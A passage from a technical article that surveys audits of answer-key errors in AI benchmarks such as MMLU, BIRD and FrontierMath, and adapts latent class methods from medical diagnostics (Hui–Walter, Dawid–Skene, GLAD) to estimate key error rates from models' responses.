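| MMLU | 100 random items from each of 57 subjects | Unclear question or options; no right option, or several; wrong key | 6.49% |
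| GSM8K | Those of 300 random items that at least one model missed | Badly written question or wrong key | 9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, chosen by an automatic filter | Tests too strict or too weak; prompt incomplete or misleading | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | Any error that led to a correction or removal | 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | Text-only questions | Answer in conflict with published research | 29% |

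Only some of the flaws counted in the MMLU figure are wrong keys. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the sampled items had some flaw, but only about 30% had a wrong key. Most of the other flawed items were unclear questions. Putting 57% into the formulas for key errors would mean using nearly twice the real value of *e*.

The 9% figure for GSM8K is a minimum because, as Vendrow and colleagues point out, their method misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the key. Their introduction gives a rate of 5%, which doesn't match their own counts.

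The SWE-bench Pro figures count flaws in tests and instructions, so they may include no answer-key errors. The benchmark asks models to change a code repository so that hidden tests pass. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks broken, and engineers in a separate campaign, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Both counts are out of all 731 tasks, but nobody looked closely at the 445 that the filter had passed, so any flaws there would raise the rate. On the other hand, the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so there is no measure of how often they would call a sound task broken. The flaws can also move scores in either direction, because tests that are too strict fail correct programs and tests that are too weak pass incomplete ones.

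FrontierMath's published error rate has risen about eightfold. Epoch AI first reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* puts the estimated error rate at the original release at 7%, counting fatal ambiguities, wrong keys and faulty checking scripts. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI, the revision a month later corrected 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). Some of the rise may come from a broader definition, since the last figure covers every problem that needed a fix, but the early reviewers probably also missed many errors. Random sampling prevents bias in which problems are checked, but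 it doesn't correct for errors that reviewers miss.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of the same name, made up of expert-level questions from many contributors. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, combined expert and AI review and found that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed evidence. Such a conflict does not prove an answer wrong, because published papers also contradict one another. The benchmark's makers then ran their own check and got 18%, according to a September 2025 update to a forum post on the audit. *About 30%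 of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that this figure covers a health-focused subset and rises to 25% under another rule for counting experts' disagreement. The counting rule may therefore explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%.

Auditors have no common standard for any of this. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews to provide "a consistent source of information on benchmark quality" (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

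### Why BIRD's rate runs from 7% to over 50%

The BIRD audits best show what drives such differences, because several teams checked the same or overlapping items. The lowest rate, 6.91%, comes from the NL2SQL-BUGs project, which gave language models a list of error types and had people examine the results. It found 106 errors in the 1,534 items of the development set. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same set manually and reported 768 errors, or 50.1%. The first number is best read as a count of errors found, since the search may have missed others.

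Two audits of BIRD Mini-Dev allow a cleaner comparison because they cover the same 498 items. SQL experts at the company Arcwise reported errors in 161, or 32%. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 263, or 52.8%. They had an AI agent test each recorded query against the database, reviewed everything it flagged, and searched the same database for more examples whenever they recognised a recurring mistake. They also included the 161 errors that Arcwise had already reported, so their search could only raise the count.

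Their definition is also strict. They count a question as flawed if it leaves open whether to return a driver's name or ID number, and a query as wrong if it computes a patient's age by subtracting the birth year from the current year. Both objections are fair, but a more lenient auditor might not count either as an error. Ambiguity, the problem in the first example, affects 78 of the 263 items, though some of those have other errors too. When Jin and colleagues corrected 100 random items from the full development set, they changed 48, including 41 where they changed the recorded query.

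The 34% that Zhou and colleagues counted by hand also mixes error types. In their larger test set of 298 items, 81% of the errors were incorrect SQL. That share can't be applied to the random sample, because 98 of the 166 errors in the larger set came from a search for queries that the BIRD team had since changed. Even if all 98 were incorrect SQL, at least 36 of the 68 errors in the random sample must have been too. The rate of plainly wrong queries is therefore between 18% and 34%. This range is more useful than the headline rates for a reader who needs *e* itself, and even at its lower end BIRD's key is very unreliable.

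### When the auditors are wrong

Every rate so far depends on people or models who also make mistakes. Auditors usually report how well they agree by means of Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two checkers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The two doctoral students who checked BIRD items for Zhou and colleagues agreed on 86% of them. Given how often each called an item wrong, they would have agreed on about 49% by chance, so kappa was 0.73. Two professors settled the disputes. Gema and colleagues measured agreement on the type of error in five MMLU subjects, and kappa ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 0.96 in formal logic. In virology, which has the highest error rate, it was 0.67. Experts have more room to differ reasonably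 over whether a question about health is clear enough than over whether a formal proof is valid.

Kappa should be interpreted alongside the error rate, because when errors are rare it can be low even if reviewers agree on most items. If two reviewers each object to 5% of items and agree on 95% of all items, kappa is only 0.47, because they would have agreed on 90.5% by chance. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since reviewers who consult the same outdated textbook can make the same mistakes.

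The Rogan–Gladen equation shows how reviewers' mistakes affect an audit's estimated error rate. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the wrong answers in a key and object to 3% of the correct ones. If 35% of the answers are wrong, they report 33.5%, which is close to the true rate. If 2% are wrong, they report 4.7%, and most of the answers they object to are correct. Reviewers' objections therefore need the most careful checking when the published error rate is low.

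One safeguard that takes little effort is to mix in items whose answers are already known to be right or wrong and count how often the reviewers misjudge them. Another is to have someone defend the key against every objection. In the medical audit, a second reviewer told to defend the published answer rejected 11 of the 136 initial objections. This removes false alarms, but the second reviewer never saw the 476 questions that had passed the first review, so could not catch any errors missed there.

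## Estimating the error rate when no answer can be trusted

The epidemiologists' latent class method needs no trusted experts. Researchers give several imperfect tests to the same people and count how often each combination of results occurs. If the tests err independently, researchers can use those counts to estimate how often each test is wrong and how common the disease is, without knowing for certain who has it. The same calculation can estimate *e* from answers that models have already given.

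### Two tests in two populations

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer tine test. The data came from a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri.

| | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
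| School district (555 people) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium (1,322 people) | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

Every cell mixes sick and healthy people. Two positive results can come from a sick person whom both tests detect or from a healthy person with two false alarms. If the tests err independently, the probabilities multiply:

share with two positives = prevalence × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂).

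The other three columns have similar equations. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population gives only three independent equations. Two populations give six equations for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

According to the solution, the Mantoux test misses 3.4% of cases and raises a false alarm for 0.7% of healthy people. The figures for the tine test are 3.1% and 1.6%. The estimated prevalence is 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. Hui and Walter could check the two miss rates against an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of those patients and the tine test missed 3.3%, close to the estimates.

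This was an easy case, however, because the two prevalences were so far apart. Hui and Walter also tried a simpler method, which treats the Mantoux test as perfect and estimates the tine test's false alarm rate from the school and its miss rate from the sanatorium. It gave almost the same answers. Their own method is more useful when no such extreme populations are available.

### Counting equations and unknowns

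Each additional test doubles the number of possible result patterns but adds only two unknowns, a sensitivity and a specificity. With *R* tests in *S* populations, there are *S* × (2ᴿ − 1) independent equations (degrees of freedom). If each test has the same error rates in every population, there are 2*R* + *S* unknowns.

| Tests | Populations | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
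| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

A third test can therefore take the place of a second population. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives an example in which three radiologists read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. All three saw thickening of the lung's lining in 34 men, and none of them saw it in 1,513. The estimated prevalence is 5.4%, and the radiologists missed an estimated 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases.

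Treating the majority opinion as the truth would have given much lower miss rates of about 15%, 25% and 16%. When two radiologists miss the same case, the majority vote labels it healthy, so their misses are not counted. The higher figures are imprecise, though, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition.

Three tests give just enough equations to find the unknowns. Four tests give six more than needed, which a statistician can use to check whether the model fits the data. At least three raters are also needed when answers have more than two categories. For four categories, Walter and Irwig count 15 equations and 27 unknowns with two raters, but 63 equations and 39 unknowns with three.

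### Assumptions, and why the count is not enough

The method requires conditional independence, meaning that the tests' mistakes are unrelated among people who have the disease, and likewise among people who don't. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Each test must also have the same sensitivity and specificity in every population, and the populations must differ in prevalence. Finally, the tests must be better than chance, which Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) express as sensitivity + specificity > 1 in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*.

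Researchers usually justify assuming independence by explaining how the tests work. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study from Nairobi, used three tests because it had only one population. It treats them as independent because they detect different antibodies and bacterial antigens. That claim can't be checked against the data, because with three tests and one population, every equation is needed to estimate the unknowns.

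Even when all the assumptions hold, having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee an answer. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. In *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) call it a common mistake to think that enough degrees of freedom make a model identifiable, and they credit Goodman with refuting this in 1974.

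Counting equations can mislead when prevalences are equal. If tuberculosis had been equally common in the school district and the sanatorium, the two rows of the table would have had the same proportions apart from random error. The six equations would have reduced to three, with infinitely many solutions. When prevalences are nearly equal, a solution exists, but small random errors in the table's counts can change it greatly.

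There is also always a mirror-image solution. The tuberculosis data would fit equally well if prevalence were 97.3% in the school district and 28.3% in the sanatorium, and both tests were nearly always wrong. No amount of data can rule this out, so the method has to assume that the tests do better than chance. Researchers accept that assumption here because they know that the tests work.

### Filling the gap with prior knowledge

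Two tests in one population give only three equations for five unknowns. As a result, in *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of 93 wound specimens, many sets of values fitted a two-test model almost equally well, and the software's answer depended on its starting point.

*Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) supplies the missing information from outside knowledge. Its example is infection with the parasitic worm *Strongyloides* among 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal. A stool examination was positive for 24.7% of them and a blood test for 77.2%. Experts gave a plausible range for each test's sensitivity and specificity, such as 5% to 45% for the sensitivity of the stool examination, which often misses the worm. The researchers treated every prevalence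 from 0% to 100% as equally likely before seeing the test results.

A program called a Gibbs sampler then combines these ranges with the data. It starts with a guess at the five unknowns and uses the probabilities that guess implies to randomly draw the number of true infections in each cell of the results table. Given those numbers, it draws new values for the unknowns, then repeats these two steps thousands of times. The values it draws for each unknown form a probability distribution. Prevalence had a median of 76% and a 95% interval of 52% to 91%.

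The interval depends heavily on the experts' prior. Before seeing the data, they put the blood test's specificity between 35% and 100%, and the data added almost nothing, narrowing the interval only to 36% to 95%. Testing more refugees would not have solved the problem, because when a model isn't identifiable, the prior affects the answer however large the sample is.

For a benchmark, the prior can come from an audit sample. Joseph and colleagues use beta distributions for their priors, and the two parameters act like counts of positives and negatives in an earlier sample. An audit that found 12 wrong keys in 200 items gives roughly a beta distribution with parameters 12 and 188 for *e*. The models' answers can then narrow that estimate, if the assumptions hold.

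### The key as one more rater

One way to apply the method to a benchmark is to treat the answer key as another fallible rater, alongside the models. The hidden category is the right answer to each question. A close precedent is *Dawid–Skene with Model*, which *CROWDLAB* (2022) uses for comparison and which treats a classifier as one more annotator alongside the human ones.

The arithmetic is simplest for two-option questions. Assume that each rater errs equally often whichever option is right, which is plausible if the options appear in random order. Each rater then has a single unknown, its accuracy *a* over all items. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

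agreement = *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ + (1 − *a*ᵢ)(1 − *a*ⱼ),

which is the same as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a*ᵢ − 1)(2*a*ⱼ − 1).

Suppose model A agrees with the key on 86% of items. The left side is 0.72, and many pairs of accuracies give that product. The key could be perfect and the model 86% accurate, or the other way round, so *e* could be anything from 0% to 14%. A second model, B, adds one unknown and two more agreement rates:

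| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| A and the key | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| B and the key | 0.815 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the two figures that involve the key and dividing by the third cancels out both models:

(2*a*_key − 1)² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81.

The square root is 0.9, so the key is right on 95% of items and *e* is 5%. Dividing 0.72 and 0.63 by 0.9 gives 0.8 and 0.7, so A's true accuracy is 90% and B's is 85%. A leaderboard would show 86% and 81.5%. The negative square root gives the mirror-image solution, in which the key is right on only 5% of items.

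With 1,000 items, the 95% interval for *e* would be about 3% to 7% from random error alone. Experts who made no mistakes would have to check about 490 items to get an interval that narrow. This comparison favors the method because it presumes that all the method's assumptions hold.

In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) prove a more general result that allows a rater to err more often on one answer than on the other. They require more than half the raters to be better than chance. If B guessed at random, for example, both its rows in the table would show an agreement of 0.5 and a product of 0, and the calculation would end in 0 divided by 0.

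An impossible result can reveal a false assumption. If A and B had agreed on only 70% of the items, the estimate of the key's accuracy would have been 103%. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) uses such failures to reject groups of classifiers whose errors are too closely related. Majority voting can't reveal the problem this way, because its estimates always lie between 0% and 100%. But an estimate in that range can still be wrong. If A and B share mistakes, they agree too often, and the formula underestimates the key's accuracy.

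For questions with *K* options, the same steps work with (*K* × agreement − 1) / (*K* − 1) in place of 2 × agreement − 1, and (*K* × accuracy − 1) / (*K* − 1) in place of 2 × accuracy − 1. This assumes that every rater's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. Walter and Irwig call that a strong assumption for medical categories. It is also doubtful for exam questions, because their writers often include one especially tempting wrong answer.

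### A wrong key as the disease

The other translation treats each item as a patient, a key error as the disease, and each model as a diagnostic test. It does not use the options.

| Medicine | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Patient | Item |
| Disease | Key error |
| Positive test | The model's answer doesn't match the key |
| Prevalence | Key error rate, *e* |
| Specificity | The model's accuracy on sound items, *a* |
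| Sensitivity | Share of key errors on which the model's answer differs from the key, 1 − *r* |

This version needs only the 1s and 0s of a response matrix, so it works for both free-form and multiple-choice answers. It also estimates *a* and *r* for every model. These values and *e* together determine whether key errors have reversed a ranking. The requirement that a test be better than chance becomes *a* > *r*, meaning that a model must match the key more often when the key is right than when it is wrong.

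A model that has learned the answer key's mistakes is poor at detecting them. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. If the detected errors are typical, its sensitivity, the share of wrong labels it disagrees with, is only 22%, compared with 62% for the others.

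Suppose three models take a benchmark of 10,000 items:

| Models whose answers don't match the key | Items |
|---|---|
| A | 1,400 |
| B | 2,300 |
| C | 2,300 |
| A and B | 550 |
| A and C | 550 |
| B and C | 700 |
| A, B and C | 326 |

If the key were perfect and the models erred independently, all three would miss about 74 of the same items (0.14 × 0.23 × 0.23 × 10,000). They all missed 326. The method attributes the extra misses to key errors, because a wrong key makes good models miss the same item.

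To turn the surplus into an estimate, first take the covariance of each pair, which is the share of items that both models missed minus the product of their separate shares. This gives 0.0228 for A and B, 0.0228 for A and C, and 0.0171 for B and C. The equivalent figure for all three models is

*t* = *m*_ABC − *m*_A*m*_BC − *m*_B*m*_AC − *m*_C*m*_AB + 2*m*_A*m*_B*m*_C = 0.0123,

where *m* stands for the share of items missed by the models in the subscript. A formula from Jaffe and colleagues then becomes

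*e*(1 − *e*) = 1 / (4 + *t*² / (product of the three covariances)) = 0.0475.

The solutions for *e* are 5% and, by symmetry, 95%. With *e* at 5%, the remaining equations imply that A answers 90% of sound items correctly and agrees with the key on 10% of items where the key is wrong. For B and C, the figures are 80% and 20%. Of the 326 items that all three missed, 288 have a wrong key and 38 are sound items that all three happened to get wrong.

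The estimate is less precise than the size of the benchmark suggests. Its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 10,000 items and 2.2 points with 1,000, so perfect experts could match it by checking a tenth as many items. Adding models would improve the precision. A greater danger is that models miss some sound items together because those items are hard, and the formula counts some of them as key errors. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives solutions of this type for three medical tests and warns that they have no basis when conditional independence fails.

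Two models are enough if the benchmark has two parts with different key error rates, as in Hui and Walter's design. Splitting it by subject would be risky, because each model's accuracy on sound items has to be the same in both parts, and models are usually better at some subjects than at others. A safer way is to have people recheck and correct a random half of the items, so that the halves differ in *e* but hardly at all in difficulty.

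### Trials on machine classifiers

*Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) adapts the medical models to computer programs that sort cases into two classes. Evans advises pairing classifiers that work on different principles, so that they don't make mistakes for the same reasons. The article illustrates the calculation with an invented example, which can't show whether the estimates are right.

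Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, compared estimates with known true values using the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which covers 569 tumours from the early 1990s with recorded diagnoses. They trained two standard classifiers, a random forest and a support vector classifier, on 200 of the tumours and tested them on the other 369. They gave each classifier different measurements to make independent errors more likely. The data had no natural second population, so they used a clustering method to split the tumours into two groups. They then applied the Hui–Walter model without the diagnoses, using a Gibbs sampler and priors that treated all error rates as equally likely.

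| | Estimate (95% interval) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest: false positive rate | 4.4% (0.4–8.1%) | 3.1% |
| Random forest: false negative rate | 31.0% (19.8–42.5%) | 21.1% |
| Support vector classifier: false positive rate | 10.1% (5.4–15.0%) | 13.2% |
| Support vector classifier: false negative rate | 45.3% (35.7–54.7%) | 45.1% |
| Share malignant, group 1 | 81.9% (69.3–94.7%) | 63.5% |
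| Share malignant, group 2 | 3.5% (0.0–8.4%) | 12.2% |

The intervals for the four error rates contain the true values, but both intervals for prevalence do not. That is a bad sign for the second translation, in which prevalence is the answer key's error rate. Slote and Lee state at the start of their results that the true values fell inside the intervals, but in their tables this is false for prevalence.

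Their counts suggest that the random forest's false negative rate differed between the two groups, although the model assumes that it is the same in both. This is a likely cause. Group 2 had 22 malignant tumours, and the random forest called only 10 tumours in that group malignant, so it missed at least 12 of the 22, or 54.5%. It missed 30 of the 142 malignant tumours overall, so it missed at most 18 of the 120 in group 1, or 15%. Splitting a benchmark into easy and hard items would cause the same problem.

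Slote and Lee's other test used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with women and men as the two populations. This time all four true error rates fell outside their estimated intervals. The method estimated false positive rates of 0.8% and 1.0%, when the true rates were 5.8% and 9.4%, and false negative rates of 39% and 21%, when the true rates were 55% and 48%. Both classifiers looked much better than they were, as Walter and Irwig would expect of raters that share mistakes. The prevalence estimates were closer. The estimate for women was 8.4%, against a true 11.0%, and the interval for men contained the true value.

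In another experiment, the program received the tumour records one at a time and updated its estimates with each one. The error rates that Slote and Lee report imply a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 0.88 for the support vector classifier and 0.84 for the random forest. The method gave 0.73 and 0.96, which ranks the two in the wrong order.

Corrada-Emmanuel had more success by searching three datasets for trios of classifiers with nearly independent errors and rejecting those that gave impossible or suspicious estimates. Estimates from the remaining trios were sometimes accurate to about 1%, but even slight correlation between errors still caused problems.

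### How far anyone has applied this to answer keys

No one appears to have published an estimate of an AI benchmark's answer-key error rate using the Hui–Walter model or a similar latent class model. SALUS comes close because it rates its rules from their votes alone, but it still relies on a hand-checked sample to estimate the error rate. Land and Bikel also study the key, flagging suspicious items with item response theory, a family of models from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability along with each question's properties.

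Most related work on language models is about errors made by an AI grader. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits a latent class model to repeated judgements by the same language model. Under some conditions, this method can estimate the language model's error rates without trusted labels, but it is more sensitive to a wrong choice of statistical model than methods that use a labelled sample.

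Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, ask when a fallible grader can rank models correctly. If the grader marks answers only as right or wrong, is better than chance and has the same error rates for every model, the order is identifiable even though its error rates are not. If the grading scale has three or more levels, the order may not be identifiable even if the grader treats all models alike. The two-level result matches the earlier finding that random key errors shrink every gap between models by the same factor when all models have the same *q*.

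Doubts about independence may explain why few people have tried the method on answer keys. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models share training data, and gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. MMLU would allow a direct test of how much the assumption matters, because Gema and colleagues have already checked 5,700 of its items. A researcher could apply the method to stored answers on those items and compare the estimated share of wrong keys with the share the experts found.

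## Inferring the right answers from many models' responses

The assumptions used to estimate how much of an answer key is wrong also help identify which entries are wrong, because they give a probability for every possible answer to every item. The standard way to compute these probabilities comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true details. On a benchmark, the models and the answer key are the observers, and the right answer is the unknown detail.

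### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Neither the right answers nor the raters' error rates are known, so the algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the two. It estimates each rater's error rates by counting errors against the current estimates of the right answers, then uses those rates in Bayes' rule to update the probability of each answer.

It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each category the rater might choose. For example, if a doctor sorts patients into four grades of fitness, the row for grade 3 might be 0%, 15%, 80% and 5%. This means the doctor correctly grades 80% of true grade 3 patients and puts 15% of them in grade 2. With four categories, the matrix has 16 entries, but only 12 are free because each row adds up to 100%.

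The algorithm has four steps:

1. Give every possible answer to an item a starting probability, usually its share of the votes. If three raters say B and one says C, B starts at 0.75 and C at 0.25.
2. Re-estimate each rater. For the entry "the truth is B and the rater says C", add up the probability of B over the items where the rater said C, then divide by the total probability of B over all the items the rater answered. The average probability of B over all items also shows how common B is.
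3. Recompute the answers. The probability of B is proportional to how common B is, multiplied by one entry from each rater's matrix: the chance of the answer that rater gave if the truth is B. Do the same for the other answers and rescale so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure", but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that different starting values can lead it to different solutions. They chose starting values more carefully, based on how often groups of raters agree. On five real datasets, this changed the share of wrong labels by at most about one percentage point compared with starting from a majority vote.

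Starting from the assumption that the key is right prevents the algorithm from finding any errors in it. Step 2 then gives the key an accuracy of 100%, and step 3 multiplies every answer that differs from the key by zero, so the key's accuracy stays at 100%. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, describe the general problem that an accuracy of exactly 0 or 1 never changes. They keep every accuracy slightly inside those limits. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, found such extreme values even in the 1979 results. Their software avoids them with a weak prior, worth about eight imaginary ratings per row of the matrix, 60% of them correct, which has little effect when a model has answered a thousand items.

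### One accuracy per model

A full confusion matrix makes sense for grades of fitness because grade 3 means the same thing for every patient. But in a multiple-choice test, option B might be a date in one question and a chemical in the next, so there is no reason to expect a model to confuse B with C in particular. If the test's makers shuffled the options, the only real pattern in the matrix would be a model's tendency to favour certain letters.

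The simpler version of the algorithm therefore gives each model a single accuracy *a* and spreads its mistakes evenly over the *K* − 1 wrong options. For 90 models, it estimates 90 accuracies instead of 1,080 free matrix entries. Zhang and colleagues prove that this version works under much milder conditions on the number of items. They compute its starting values with the agreement formula used above to find the accuracy of a key and two models. In step 2, a model's new accuracy is simply the average probability of the answers it gave.

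The full matrix is still useful when each option means the same thing in every question. In a test of yes-or-no questions, some models may answer "yes" too often, and a single accuracy figure would not show that.

### A four-option item

Suppose a question has four options, each equally likely to be correct before we see any answers. Three models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 all answer B, while the answer key, with an accuracy of 0.95, lists C. If the correct answer is B, the models were right, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the key gave one particular wrong option, with probability 0.05 / 3. If the correct answer is C, the key was right and each model picked the same particular wrong option.

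| Right answer | Product of the four probabilities | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.0167 = 0.00840 | 0.9747 |
| C | 0.0333 × 0.0667 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.00021 | 0.0245 |
| A | 0.0333 × 0.0667 × 0.1 × 0.0167 = 0.000004 | 0.0004 |
| D | the same as A | 0.0004 |

B has a probability of about 0.97, even though the key is more accurate than any of the models. Each vote multiplies the odds of its answer by *a*(*K* − 1) / (1 − *a*), which is 27, 12 and 7 for the models and 57 for the key. The odds of B against C are therefore 27 × 12 × 7 / 57, or about 40 to 1. The best model alone would not have outweighed the key (27 against 57), but the best two together would have (27 × 12 = 324 against 57).

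The number of options also matters. On a true-or-false question, the same votes would give the models' answer only a 0.82 probability of being right, because two wrong models must give the same answer. With four options, models that make independent mistakes seldom choose the same wrong answer, so agreement is stronger evidence. These calculations assume independence, and the probability can be far lower when the models tend to make the same mistakes.

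In the next round of the algorithm, this item adds 0.97 to each model's count of right answers and 0.02 to the key's. The estimate of *e* is the average probability, over all items, that the key is wrong.

### When weighting helps and when it hurts

Zhang and colleagues compared the algorithm with a majority vote on five tasks where crowd workers had labelled items whose true labels were known.

| Task | Items | Workers | Wrong labels, majority vote | Wrong labels, Dawid–Skene |
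|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 39 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Whether one text implies another | 800 | 164 | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Document quality | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 52 | 19.6% | 16.7% |
| Relevance of web search results | 2,665 | 177 | 26.9% | 15.7% |

Weighting helps most when a few good raters are outnumbered by many bad ones. Gao and Zhou analyse a very large crowd in which a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses between two options. If the number of experts is the square root of the size of the crowd, a majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time. With many fewer experts, a majority vote is no better than a coin toss, while Dawid–Skene identifies the experts and uses their answers. Leading language models differ much less in accuracy. On four-option items, a vote from a model with 92% accuracy multiplies the odds in favour of its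 answer by 34.5, and a vote from one with 90% accuracy multiplies them by 27, so weighted and unweighted votes from a panel of such models give almost the same answers.

Weighting can also do harm. In another of Gao and Zhou's examples, half the raters are 80% accurate on a common type of item and guess on a rare type, while the other half are 80% accurate on the rare type and guess on the common one. Over all items, the second group look like guessers, so the algorithm gives them almost no weight and labels the rare items from the votes of the first group, who are guessing. A majority vote among many raters gets nearly all of both types right. The same failure could occur on a benchmark with a few law questions among thousands of mathematics questions, because a single accuracy per model can't reflect that a model is good at law.

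Auditors can estimate accuracies separately for each subject if there are enough items. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) presents a more flexible method for panels of language models that judge answers as right or wrong, or choose the better of two. A small language model reads each question and helps predict the judgements, and one variant lets a judge's estimated skill change with the question. Plain Dawid–Skene beat a majority vote on all three tasks tested, and SkillAggregation beat Dawid–Skene on most of them. The researchers still relied on some trusted answers, using 250 labelled examples per task to choose among trained versions.

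### Adding the difficulty of items

Dawid–Skene treats all items with the same right answer as equally hard. GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β. On a two-option item,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the key error rate. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1 but only 55% of the time when β = 0.1. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, go further and also model how well an item separates good raters from bad ones and how easy it is to guess.

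GLAD gives better-calibrated probabilities where the raters are split, because it can attribute their disagreement to a hard item instead of lowering everyone's estimated ability. It has less effect on which answers are chosen. The log-odds between the two options are β times the difference in total ability between the raters who chose each one, so the option whose raters have more total ability wins however hard the item is. Difficulty can change the winner only indirectly, through the estimates of ability. GLAD also can't detect a trick question that misleads every model, because their agreement on the same wrong answer makes the item look easy.

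### Ordering models without inferring the answers

Spectral methods skip the item answers and work from how strongly each pair of models agrees. Fabio Parisi and colleagues published one for two-option questions in 2014. Code the two answers as +1 and −1 and calculate the covariance of each pair of models. If their errors are independent,

covariance of models *i* and *j* = (1 − *b*²)(2π*ᵢ* − 1)(2π*ⱼ* − 1),

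where π is a model's balanced accuracy and *b* is the share of items whose right answer is +1 minus the share whose right answer is −1. The entire table of covariances therefore comes from one list of numbers, with one number per model. An eigenvector calculation, a standard operation on such tables, recovers the list, and sorting it ranks the models.

Suppose three models have balanced accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%. If the two answers are equally common, the list is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. If 90% of the right answers are +1, every number is multiplied by 0.6, giving 0.48, 0.24 and 0.24. The ranking stays the same, but anyone who assumed the two answers were equally common would estimate the balanced accuracies as 74%, 62% and 62%.

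Parisi and colleagues only ranked the models. Jaffe and colleagues extended the method to estimate *b* from the covariances of three models at a time, which let them estimate each model's sensitivity and specificity. Spectral calculations need no starting guess, and their results can serve as a good starting point for EM. Their main limitation, shown by Jaffe and colleagues, is that pairwise agreement can't generally recover every entry of the confusion matrices when there are more than two categories.

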